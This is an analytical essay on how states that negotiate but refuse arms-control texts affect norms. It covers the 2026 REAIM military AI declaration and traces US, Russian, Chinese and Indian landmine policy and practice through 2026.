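# What engaged non-signatories reveal about the durability of military AI norms

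## What is an engaged non-signatory, and how can its effect on a norm be judged?

An engaged non-signatory is a state that takes part in negotiating or reviewing an international commitment but does not accept it. Such states are common in arms control. Governments have written treaties that ban antipersonnel mines (the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty), ban weapons that scatter many small bomblets (the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions) and set conditions on international arms transfers (the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty). Some heavily armed states worked on these treaties, or lobbied over them from outside the talks, but did not join. Since 2023 governments have also negotiated texts on the military use of artificial intelligence. The main ones are political commitments that are not legally binding.

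In February 2026, delegations from 85 states attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 states endorsed the closing text. The United States and China attended but declined to endorse it, although it would have placed no legal duty on them. The effect of their refusal is not obvious, because a state can follow a text it has not endorsed or ignore one it has. Still, governments usually have a reason for refusing even a non-binding commitment.

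Whether a state's refusal to sign matters depends on how it affects the norm behind the text. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Judging a refusal requires knowing what signing would have required of the state, what the state does anyway, and how much of that behaviour results from the norm.

### How a state accepts a rule

A state that negotiates a treaty takes on almost no obligations, even if its diplomats propose wording, win concessions and help to adopt the final text. Signature usually follows. With most multilateral arms treaties, signing announces an intention to join but does not yet bind the state to the terms. The state binds itself by ratifying, a formal act that in many countries needs the legislature's consent. A state that did not sign can bind itself in one step by acceding. Once the treaty is in force, its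 parties must carry it out. Ratification also makes bad behaviour more politically damaging. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a government risks more of its reputation by joining a treaty than by merely announcing a policy.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it does not yet have to carry it out, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty comes from Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in full in Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*. A signatory can end the duty by making "its intention clear not to become a party". Gragl and Fitzmaurice's *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* calls the obligation relatively vague, because the article does not settle when a state has breached it or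 what follows if it has. Article 18 also does not apply to a state that negotiated a treaty but never signed it.

States endorse nonbinding texts rather than ratify them, and no equivalent of Article 18 applies. In the 2026 summit text, whose verbs are typical, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders" to take a series of steps. Many of these are softly worded: to "consider" risk assessments before deployment, to "encourage" the naming of a responsible national official, and to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" (REAIM, 2026). The firmer wording mostly refers to existing law, as in the call for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons consistent with states' present obligations. A state that declines to endorse the text keeps all of those obligations. It withholds only a political promise, which it can still make later. The list of endorsing states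 in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) has grown to 45, still without the United States or China.

The boundary between a treaty and a political promise can be unclear, because a document's title does not determine which it is. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that works to codify international law, is now trying to clarify the boundary. Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on nonbinding agreements to the Commission in June 2026. According to the Russian legal research centre ICLRC, the conclusions are meant to help states distinguish such agreements from treaties, not to turn them into treaties.

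### When a rule binds states that never accepted it

Customary international law is the exception to the principle that states choose their obligations. It binds states generally, without signature, once there is a general practice among states and they accept it as law, a condition called *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) require the practice to be widespread, representative and consistent, though not perfect or universal. A treaty rule can become custom in this way and so bind states outside the treaty.

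The conduct of outsiders therefore has legal weight. When a party to a treaty destroys its mines, it may only be carrying out the treaty, so its conduct does not by itself show that it thinks every state must do the same. When a non-party acts in line with the treaty, the International Law Commission allows that this may be evidence of acceptance as law, but only "in the absence of any explanation to the contrary". A statement made at the time that no such rule exists may cancel the effect. This is one reason the exact wording of a great power's policy matters. A government that gives up a weapon but says it does so as policy, not law, follows the norm without helping to make it customary law.

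The Commission also treats a negative vote, an abstention or a dissociation from consensus as possible evidence that a state does not accept a text as law, and it applies this to nonbinding resolutions of intergovernmental conferences. It gives particular weight to "specially affected States", those most involved in the activity a rule concerns, and says the phrase does not refer to a state's relative power. For a rule about military AI, the states that build and field the systems would presumably qualify, which would give the absence of the United States and China legal as well as diplomatic significance. But no text on military AI is close enough to being accepted as law for their absence to be decisive.

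A state can avoid being bound by an emerging customary rule if it becomes a persistent objector. It must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make the objection known to other states, and maintain it. Objecting after the rule has formed does not exempt a state, and a state that abandons its objection becomes bound. Staying out of a treaty is therefore probably not enough, since a state may do so for many reasons and say nothing about the rule. If a large number of states object, no customary rule forms.

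"Engaged non-signatory" is a working label, not a legal category. The law of treaties distinguishes negotiating states, signatories, parties and third states, and the label can apply to states in more than one of these groups. It covers a state that negotiated a treaty but never signed it, and one that signed but later withdrew its signature. For a nonbinding text, it means a state that took part but did not endorse the result. The label is useful because these states all helped shape the rule, know what it would commit them to, and deliberately refused it, which the legal terms don't capture.

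### Following, shaping and eroding

An engaged non-signatory can follow, shape or erode a rule that it has refused. It can shape the rule by changing its content, its scope, its legal force or the forum in which states discuss it, either during the negotiation or for years afterwards. It can erode the rule through breaches, the justifications it gives for them, or withdrawals. In strict law, a state cannot breach or withdraw from a treaty it never joined. A breach here means conduct contrary to the norm, and a withdrawal means withdrawing a signature, an endorsement or a national policy that had kept the state close to the rule.

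A single state can fit all three descriptions. It may insist on a weaker text, refuse to sign even that, observe most of it for ten years and then ship a weapon the text prohibits to an ally.

Following needs more care than the other two because it is easy to see but hard to interpret. *Conformity* is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason. *Influence* is the part of that conformity that would not have happened without the norm. A landlocked state conforms to a ban on naval mines, but the ban has had no influence on it. Conformity can be observed, at least where armed forces do not hide what they do, but judging influence always requires a comparison with a world without the norm, which nobody can observe.

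### Why agreement between rule and behaviour proves little

A rule's influence might be judged by checking whether the states that accepted it kept their promise. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had done much of this checking and found that states generally keep their treaties, with little need for enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this finding but disputed what it meant.

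Downs and colleagues make their argument with a story about school orchestras. A school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that has not reduced its support for music. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But she has not checked whether the orchestras with little time to rehearse chose easier pieces, as they may have done. States likewise choose which treaties to write and join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A clean compliance record is therefore informative only if one knows how difficult the treaty was to comply with. Downs and colleagues measure this by the treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

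By that measure some famous arms agreements were shallow. The interim agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty, between the world wars, had a far worse compliance record. It limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came out closer to 36,000, and Japan broke the rules on a larger scale, often in secret. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a few prominent cases and has exceptions. The strategic arms reduction agreements at the end of the Cold War cut warheads by about 40 percent with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues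 reply that one of the two rivals was then collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without a treaty. The reply is fair, but it also shows how easily an inconvenient case can be explained away when a treaty's effect is judged against a guess about what would have happened without it.

A later exchange quantified the problem using monetary commitments, for which there are good data, rather than weapons. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used records on up to 133 member states from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (about 26 percent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76 percent) for states that had not. Taken at face value, the gap would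 suggest that the treaty reduced the rate of restrictions by 50 percentage points.

Beth Simmons, who first studied these data, had controlled for the measurable differences between the two groups and put the effect at up to 27 points. Von Stein objected that states also differ in ways nobody can measure, such as their commitment to open markets. She compared the situation to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the years just before signature, so much of the improvement came before there was any obligation. Using a model that tried to allow for the unmeasured differences, von Stein estimated the effect at about 13 points and concluded that the legal commitment itself had little influence.

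Simmons and Hopkins answered that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. It may attract the states most willing to comply and still hold them to their commitments when circumstances change. They added that early compliance does not show that the treaty had no effect, since a government that plans to sign has good reason to start complying beforehand. They also reran the analysis and found that correcting for selection alone lowered the estimated effect by only about 4 points. The rest of the gap between the estimates of 27 and 13 points came from other modelling choices, such as how to treat the passage of time. When they compared signatories with closely matched non-signatories, they found an effect near the original estimate.

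The size of the effect therefore remains unsettled, even for a rule with thirty years of yearly data, but neither side defends the raw gap of 50 points. There is much less data on weapons rules, and often the raw gap is all that anyone reports.

An engaged non-signatory can help draft a rule and make it easier to follow before refusing to sign it. If its negotiators remove the provisions that would have hurt it, conforming later requires little restraint. An observer who looks only at the state's behaviour will then mistake its influence on the drafting for restraint.

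### What outsiders can show

Even so, outsiders are a useful test because they have no treaty obligation that could explain their conformity. Selection should also work in the opposite direction. If states that find a rule easy to follow tend to join, those that stay out should include the ones that find it burdensome, and their conformity would be more surprising. Von Stein found that the unmeasured traits that kept states from signing also seemed to make them less likely to comply, though she calls her results less conclusive for non-signatories.

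International lawyers became interested in the same group of states for a different reason. The jurist Richard Baxter pointed out that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside whose conduct could show that the rule has become custom. *Professor Baxter's Legacy*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), sets out this paradox. The few states left outside may also be unusual. For weapons treaties, they include several of the largest military powers, so the sample is small and odd, but it contains the states that matter most.

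An outsider may conform because it has no need of the weapon. It may be at peace, have a newer weapon that does the job better, or have a stockpile that has decayed beyond use. It may also have refused the treaty for reasons unrelated to the weapon, such as a dislike of inspections or a legislature that will not ratify anything. In all these cases the state's behaviour matches the rule, but the norm did not cause it. Adam Bower's book *Norms without the Great Powers*, discussed in E-International Relations' *Review*, is about whether treaties made without the most powerful states are worthwhile. The answer depends a good deal on distinguishing such cases from real influence.

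One way to estimate a norm's effect on non-signatories is to compare the banned weapon with a similar legal one. Suppose that states that stayed outside a treaty used a weapon in 60 percent of their wars before the treaty banned it and in 20 percent afterwards. Suppose also that, over the same periods, their use of a legal weapon with a similar military purpose fell from 60 percent of their wars to 40 percent. Something other than the ban, perhaps better guided missiles or a different kind of war, reduced use of the legal weapon by 20 points. If it reduced use of the banned weapon by the same amount, the norm accounts for only 20 points of that weapon's 40-point fall.

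The calculation depends on the large assumption that, without the norm, use of the two weapons would have fallen by the same amount. This could be false in several ways, so the estimate of the norm's effect could be too high or too low. States that gave up the banned weapon may have turned to the legal one instead. If this substitution kept the legal weapon's use 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been, the general decline was really 30 points and the norm's effect was only 10. Or the stigma attached to the banned weapon may have spread to the legal one. If that accounts for 10 points of the legal weapon's decline, the general decline was only 10 points and the norm's effect was 30. The banned weapon may also have become obsolete sooner for technical reasons, in which case the calculation wrongly attributes that part of its decline to the norm.

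The small number of wars also makes the estimate fragile. If the outsiders fought ten wars in the later period, 20 percentage points is two wars, and one doubtful report of use would halve the estimate. For real weapons and real great powers, this method is unlikely to produce a very reliable estimate. It is still useful because analysts must ask what else was changing at the time and state the comparison behind any claim of influence.

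### Three tests of durability

A norm may influence behaviour in peacetime but not in war. Its *durability* is how well it keeps limiting behaviour when what it forbids becomes useful or when a government changes. One can test durability in three ways without estimating the norm's influence exactly.

The most direct test is what a state does when it wants the weapon. A year without use by a state that is short of ammunition, whose enemy uses the weapon freely and whose generals have asked for it is much stronger evidence than ten years without use by a state at peace. Simmons and Hopkins make a similar point about parties to treaties: even a sincere government will meet unforeseen conditions that tempt it to break its word, and those conditions test whether its commitment constrains it. The temptation is greater for a non-signatory, which has made no such commitment. Use in battle is only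 part of the evidence, because a state may refrain from firing a weapon but still make it, store it or give it to others.

When a state does act against the norm, its explanation is also evidence. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule confirms the rule, even if the defence is weak. The International Law Commission repeats the passage in its commentary. The Court was discussing customary rules that bound both states, so applying its reasoning to a treaty that one state has refused is only an analogy. An outsider can also truthfully say that it never agreed to the rule, a defence that a party lacks. This reply leaves the rule intact among its members but denies that it is a general one. Saying that the rule is obsolete, or was always a mistake, does more damage because other governments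 can use the same argument. A denial is ambiguous, though a state that hides or lies about its use of a weapon at least expects consequences if it is found out. But explanations are easy to give, and a government that pleads an exception in every war is not following the rule in practice.

The remaining test is whether restraint survives a change of government. A new government is legally bound by a treaty its country has ratified, and can leave only by formally withdrawing on the treaty's terms. It can drop a national policy with a memorandum, and an endorsement by not repeating it. The United States endorsed the REAIM summit text in 2024 but declined to endorse the 2026 text, after a change of president. This shows a change in what the US government was willing to endorse, but does not yet show a change in what its armed forces do. The test can hardly be applied to the other two large powers,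 Russia and China. Vladimir Putin has been president or prime minister of Russia since 1999, and Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. Long restraint by either country may therefore reflect one leader's preferences as easily as a settled norm, so any judgment has to rely more on the country's wartime record.

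## How far has the United States followed the landmine ban it never signed?

In September 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines, according to *United States*, a profile by Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Three years later it refused to sign the treaty that banned them. Since then it has used, made and exported very few antipersonnel mines, but its official policy has changed each time the presidency changed parties.

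### The exceptions Washington wanted at Oslo

The US government wanted a ban but preferred a different forum from the one that produced the treaty. In November 1996 it introduced a UN General Assembly resolution in favour of an international agreement (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2021). In January 1997 American officials took the idea to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (Kozaryn, *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban*, 1997). The Conference decides by consensus, so any member could block a ban there. Canada and a group of mostly smaller states had meanwhile started a faster negotiation outside the UN. The United States joined it in August 1997, a few weeks before the final drafting conference opened in Oslo.

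The American delegation asked for three main exceptions. It wanted to keep using antipersonnel mines in Korea, where they were part of the defence against an invasion from the North. It wanted up to nine years before the main obligations applied to it. It also wanted the definition of "antipersonnel mine" to exclude those in *mixed systems*, such as the air-dropped Gator, which scatter anti-tank and antipersonnel mines from the same container. The antipersonnel mines are meant to stop enemy soldiers from walking up and removing the anti-tank ones.

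Other delegations had good reasons to refuse. An exception for Korea would have given every state with a hostile neighbour grounds to ask for its own. Under the American definition, the same small mine would have been legal or illegal depending on what else was in the container. Campaigners and the states leading the talks had also committed themselves to a ban without exceptions. Their supporters among the delegations had the two-thirds majority needed to adopt a text, so no single state could block it. President Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

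The final text forbids members to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", or to help anyone else do so. It has no Korean exception and no nine-year delay, and it permits no reservations. It does permit anti-tank mines, even those fitted with antihandling devices, which explode when someone tampers with them. American officials complained that this protected other armies' way of guarding anti-tank mines but banned the American one. Around 2000 the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the treaty's members had still not agreed on which antihandling devices it allowed.

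People usually cite Korea as the reason the United States refused to sign, and so does the Congressional Research Service. Mixed systems probably mattered about as much. When Clinton later set dates for giving up antipersonnel mines, he exempted those in mixed systems, as Human Rights Watch has noted.

The United States failed to shape the part of the treaty it cared about most. The treaty banned weapons that American forces had in service and expected to use. The country's later behaviour is more informative because its diplomats had not made the rule easy for it to follow.

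### American practice against the treaty's terms

In the 1991 Gulf War, before the ban existed, US forces laid 117,634 antipersonnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. The only well-documented use since then was in Afghanistan in 2002, when special operations troops laid antipersonnel mines while waiting to be picked up by helicopter, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The Stimson Center, a research institute, counts only one mine in that incident.

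A few other reports are harder to classify. FCNL mentions reports that US forces used Claymore mines in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. The treaty allows Claymores, which spray fragments in one direction, when a soldier sets them off, but not when a victim does so by touching a tripwire. *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) also mentions unconfirmed reports that American aircraft dropped Gator mines in Afghanistan in 2001.

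The United States has followed the ban more closely on production. It has made no antipersonnel mines since 1997, and ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) does not include it among the twelve countries listed as producers. According to Landmine Monitor, its armed services had gone years without funding any victim-activated munition, and the planned replacement for Gator reportedly complies with the treaty.

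Congress banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused the ban. Human Rights Watch found that some small transfers continued, presumably for training or research. The treaty lets its members transfer mines for training in detection and clearance, so these transfers may not have departed much from its terms. The export ban held until 2024.

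American practice departs furthest from the treaty on stockpiling. Members must destroy their stocks within four years of joining. The US stock fell from about 10.4 million antipersonnel mines in 2002 to just over 3 million in 2014, Landmine Monitor reports, and the State Department still put it at about 3 million in 2022. In 2000 Human Rights Watch listed seven treaty members, including Germany, Japan and Britain (on Diego Garcia), on whose territory it believed the United States was storing or had stored antipersonnel mines.

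The treaty also asks members that can afford it to help with clearance, and the United States long did more of this than most of them. In 2024 it was still one of the three largest donors, with Germany and the European Union. In 2025 the second Trump administration ordered some mine-clearing organisations to stop work and ended or let lapse nearly 100 security assistance programmes, including some for demining, according to the news site Common Dreams. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* reports that, at the launch of that year's Landmine Monitor, its editors said clearance programmes had shrunk or closed, and blamed American cuts in particular.

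American diplomats have attended the treaty's meetings as observers and announced stricter policies at two of them, in 2014 and 2022. But the United States has abstained every year since 1997 on the General Assembly resolution that supports the treaty. In 2024 the vote was 173 to 1, with 14 abstentions. These abstentions make it hard to present American restraint as support for a ban under customary international law.

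CNA, a nonprofit research organisation, judged in early 2024 that the United States had followed most of the treaty's terms. That was fair at the time for use, production and transfer, but it was never true of stockpiles.

### Seven policies in thirty years

The Stimson Center counted seven American landmine policies between 1996 and 2024. The first, issued by Clinton in 1996, ended the use of *persistent* antipersonnel mines outside Korea. A persistent mine stays live until someone clears it or sets it off. A non-persistent mine has a timer that destroys it and a battery that eventually runs down, disabling the mine even if the timer fails. After refusing the treaty, Clinton set a goal of joining it by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon spent over $319 million on alternatives between 1999 and 2004.

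In 2004 the George W. Bush administration rejected the treaty and dropped the goal of joining it. It also promised to stop using persistent mines, both anti-personnel and anti-tank, anywhere after 2010, including in Korea. According to Landmine Monitor, the United States reported to its partners in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2012 that it had kept the promise.

The treaty bans mines that a person sets off but allows those that a vehicle sets off. Bush's policy instead distinguished mines by whether they switch themselves off. It gave up anti-tank mines without this feature, which the treaty allows, and kept self-destructing antipersonnel mines, which the treaty bans. Every later administration has kept this distinction, whatever else it added.

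The timers' reliability is disputed. According to FCNL, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that such mines failed in the Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. The newest American mines date from 1997, and the Stimson Center argues that nobody can now predict how often they will fail.

The Obama administration moved back towards the treaty. In June 2014, at a treaty conference in Maputo, Mozambique, it promised not to produce or acquire more antipersonnel mines, even to replace old ones, Common Dreams (2014) reported. Later that year it gave up using them outside Korea. It also made joining the treaty an American goal again, though Just Security, a law and policy forum, observed that it gave no date.

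President Trump cancelled all of this in January 2020 and allowed commanders to use non-persistent antipersonnel mines anywhere in the world. The Pentagon justified the change by citing competition with other great powers. Its view of the weapon changed little after President Biden took office. According to Janes, a defence publisher, a Pentagon spokesman still called landmines "a vital tool" in April 2021, and the press secretary said that response was accurate but that the policy was under review.

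Biden restored the Obama policy in June 2022, at another treaty meeting, and members including Germany and Norway praised the decision. *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022) reports that by then the United States had no active minefields of its own even in Korea, where the policy allows them, since the mines along the border belonged to South Korea. The Stimson Center concludes that these mines do not prevent the United States from joining the treaty. But members may not help others use mines, and American troops would fight a Korean war beside an army that relies on them, so Korea is probably still an obstacle to joining.

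The Biden policy barred transfers of antipersonnel mines except for mine clearance or destruction, and barred helping anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids. In November 2024 the administration decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it approved a second batch. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, said that Russian infantry were now advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Officials called the decision a "limited exception" to the transfer policy, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The charity Humanity & Inclusion said in *Transfer of U.S. antipersonnel landmines to Ukraine puts civilians at risk* that the decision directly contradicted the policy. Ukraine belongs to the treaty, so the United States was also helping a member break it. Abramson could not establish whether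 the transfers continued under Trump.

### The memo of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that undid the Biden policy. The Washington Post revealed it on 19 December in a report that the Daily Herald also ran, as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. In the memo, the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, removed all geographic limits on landmines. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each region, may authorise non-persistent mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They don't have to tell the secretary until afterwards.

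An interim policy attached to the memo keeps three older restraints. US forces must still obey the CCW's amended mines protocol, to which the United States is a party. The protocol requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, record minefields, and ensure that antipersonnel mines delivered from a distance self-destruct. US forces also still may not use persistent mines of any kind, and every mine they activate must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days. The last two restraints go further than the protocol, which lets armies lay persistent antipersonnel mines by hand inside marked and guarded areas.

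Much of the 2025 policy's wording comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). In 2020, however, the Pentagon was still disposing of the persistent mines left in storage, while under the 2025 policy it destroys only mines that are unsafe or no longer work. Any usable persistent mines will stay in the depots, forbidden for now but available if a later secretary changes the rule. Hegseth's list of five things he expected in the final policy did not include a ban on persistent mines.

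The memo rescinds a Biden directive whose title mentions the US programme supporting mine clearance, but it directs officials to consult the State Department about continuing the programme. The Washington Post seems to have misread the memo when it reported that the programme had been cancelled. The cuts to mine clearance had come earlier and by other means.

Hegseth asked for a final policy within 90 days, a deadline that passed at the beginning of March 2026. No final policy is publicly known. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking the Pentagon what its landmine policy was, in a letter published as *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026). Under its own terms, the interim policy stays in force until Hegseth signs another.

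Legal form explains some of what survived. The United States would have to withdraw formally from the protocol to escape it, while a president can drop a policy more easily than a treaty, as CNA notes. Obama imposed the geographic limit as a policy, Trump lifted it, Biden restored it and Trump lifted it again. The ban on persistent mines is also only a policy, but it has outlasted all of these reversals, most likely because it hardly restricts commanders. Since 2011 all the mines in active American service have had self-destruct timers, so the ban rules out nothing that commanders planned to use. The geographic limit, which was repeatedly reversed, did restrict them.

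### The mines near Shiraz

On 26 March 2026, a month into the American and Israeli war on Iran, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published pictures of metal objects scattered near the southern city of Shiraz and said they had killed several people. The investigative group Bellingcat traced some of the objects to the village of Kafari, about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. According to CBS News, three weapons specialists told Bellingcat that the objects appeared to be BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank type that the Gator system scatters. Four experts consulted by the Washington Post agreed. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a square casing on one example indicated that it had come from an air-dropped cluster bomb. Altman and colleagues considered it possible but unlikely that Iran had planted the mines or made copies. The United States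 is the only party to the war known to own the Gator system.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment. On 4 April it released photographs of F-16 fighters on their way to operations over Iran. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identifies the bombs under their wings as CBU-89s, which carry Gator mines. The photographs make it more likely that the United States used such mines, but they do not show what fell on Kafari.

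The treaty permits anti-tank mines, so this case departs from it only if the bombs also held antipersonnel mines. A CBU-89 normally holds 72 anti-tank mines and 22 antipersonnel ones. The antipersonnel mines are easy to recognize by the four ports on top that fire tripwires, and no published image from Shiraz shows one. Altman and colleagues note that the Pentagon has at least tested loads with only anti-tank mines, and The Aviationist suggests that the air force may have removed the antipersonnel mines to protect civilians.

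However, the sample is only four mines, seen by Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist who visited the village with Iranian officials. Four mines drawn at random from a standard load would all be anti-tank mines about one time in three. With ten mines, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Iran had every reason to publicise an antipersonnel mine if it found one, which lends some support to an anti-tank-only load. On present evidence that is the better guess, but not by a wide margin. Human Rights Watch put the question to Hegseth and asked for an answer by 17 April.

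### How well the restraint has held

American forces spent most of the years between 1991 and 2024 hunting insurgents and had little need for minefields, so their restraint was barely tested. The treaty permits anti-tank mines, which US aircraft drop from the same bombs as the banned antipersonnel mines. Before Shiraz, the last known American use of scatterable anti-tank mines was also in 1991. Use of the permitted weapon had stopped along with use of the banned one, so the ban may explain little of the decline. However, the usual Gator load contains both types, so an officer who wanted to avoid the banned mines also had to forgo the permitted ones, and the ban may have suppressed both.

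The Pentagon's spending is better evidence of the ban's influence. Without the ban, the Pentagon would have had much less reason to spend $319 million on alternatives to antipersonnel mines, or to develop a successor to Gator that complies with a treaty the United States had refused to join.

After 32 years of restraint on transfers, the United States sent landmines to Ukraine when they became useful there. There had been no change of government. Biden had called Trump's landmine policy "reckless" as a candidate, and he broke the American promise 29 months after renewing it himself. But his officials described the transfer as an exception, which left the rule in place.

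Hegseth's justification does the norm more harm, because any army could use it. He argues that mines save soldiers' lives and make a small force more effective, and that non-persistent mines pose an acceptable risk to civilians. Former senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the American restrictions on mine exports, said the new policy "invites other nations to do the same". Five European members have left the treaty, but they announced their decisions months before the memo and gave Russia as the reason.

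American practice on landmines has changed less than American policy. From January 2020 to June 2022 commanders were allowed to use non-persistent antipersonnel mines anywhere, but none is reported to have done so. They have had the same permission since December 2025, and in that time the United States has fought a war in which mines were plainly useful. If the bombs dropped near Shiraz held only anti-tank mines, the air force left out the banned type even though its own rules allowed it, but perhaps only because anti-tank mines suited the targets, since missile launchers are vehicles. If the bombs carried the standard mix of anti-tank and antipersonnel mines, the United States has used in war one of the mixed systems that it failed to get exempted from the ban at Oslo.

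## Have Russia, China and India kept to the landmine ban, and why have members left it?

Thirty-one states were outside the Mine Ban Treaty in late 2025, and the most heavily armed of them were Russia, China, India and the United States. Unlike the United States, the other three did not negotiate over the text at Oslo. They preferred the CCW, where one member's objection can stop a new rule, and they belong to its amended mines protocol, which restricts antipersonnel mines without banning them. All three have at times sent observers to the Mine Ban Treaty's meetings, so they count as engaged non-signatories, but they were less involved with the ban than the United States was.

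### Russia

Before 2022, Russian diplomats said they shared the goal of a world without mines but needed the weapon to guard long borders. Russia showed little restraint even then, since its forces laid mines in Chechnya after 1997. The army destroyed millions of old mines, a step towards the treaty's terms, but still held about 26.5 million in 2004. Armies also have reason to get rid of ageing explosives whatever the law requires.

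Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine there, according to ICBL-CMC, which describes this as the most widespread use anywhere in decades. Factory markings show that Russia was still producing some of these mines in 2021. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), dates extensive Russian use to 2014.

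Russia also abstained for more than two decades on the yearly General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against the resolution. It could have kept abstaining while its army laid mines, as several other countries that use mines do, so the vote looks like a deliberate rejection of the rule.

Even so, Russian media use the rule to criticise Ukraine. In November 2026 the state news agency Sputnik reported that campaigners had found Ukraine making and using antipersonnel mines in violation of the treaty and holding about 3.4 million of them (*人权组织：基辅方面违反国际公约生产并使用杀伤人员地雷*, 2026). The report covers only Ukraine. Sputnik presumably expected readers to think worse of a government that uses mines, which is weak evidence that the stigma survives.

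### China

China has come closer to following the treaty than Russia or India has. Landmine Monitor used to estimate the Chinese stockpile at 110 million antipersonnel mines, and in 2014 China said that it had fewer than five million. The difference between these figures doesn't show how many mines China destroyed, because the older one was an outside estimate and China did not make clear whether the newer one includes mines scattered from aircraft or rockets. In 1996 China stopped exporting mines that don't meet the requirements of the CCW protocol, and officials have since said that it exports none at all.

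China also began to vote for the General Assembly resolution in 2005, after years of abstaining, and it was not among the 14 states that abstained in 2024. A state can vote for the resolution without endorsing a total ban. Singapore, which is also outside the treaty, voted in favour in 2024 but said that a blanket ban on antipersonnel mines "may be counterproductive". ICBL-CMC still lists China as a producer because China has not promised to stop production permanently, although there is no sign that it is making antipersonnel mines now.

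Another explanation for China's record is that it has not needed landmines, having fought no large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The record is equally consistent with a norm that restrains China and with an army that has had no use for minefields and has cleared out old stock to meet the CCW's technical standards.

### India

Indian diplomats say their country supports the treaty's humanitarian aims and an eventual ban, but cannot join because of its particular security needs. India has abstained on the General Assembly resolution every year since 1997. ICBL-CMC lists India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as the four states that appear to be actively producing or developing antipersonnel mines.

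India's restraint on landmines failed the only time it was seriously tested. After gunmen attacked the parliament in Delhi in December 2001, the army mobilised against Pakistan and laid roughly two million mines along the border within a few months. It then spent years removing them. Landmine Monitor has not reported use on that scale by India since, but India has not carried out a comparable mobilisation either. When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, they mainly used missiles, drones and aircraft, and minefields would have been of little help.

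India gave up exporting landmines in 1996. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts the virtual end of transfers among the treaty's achievements, but Russia, China, India and the United States had all announced at least partial limits on exports before the treaty existed. The campaign against mines was already under way, so the emerging norm may have influenced those limits.

### What has changed since 1999

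Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, published on 24 November, found new use of antipersonnel mines by the armed forces of five states (Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran) and by armed groups in twelve countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). It also found evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia but did not establish who laid them. Its early editions, from around 1999, named between ten and fifteen governments as users. Fewer governments lay mines today, but Ukraine is a member of the treaty and Russia has one of the largest armies in the world.

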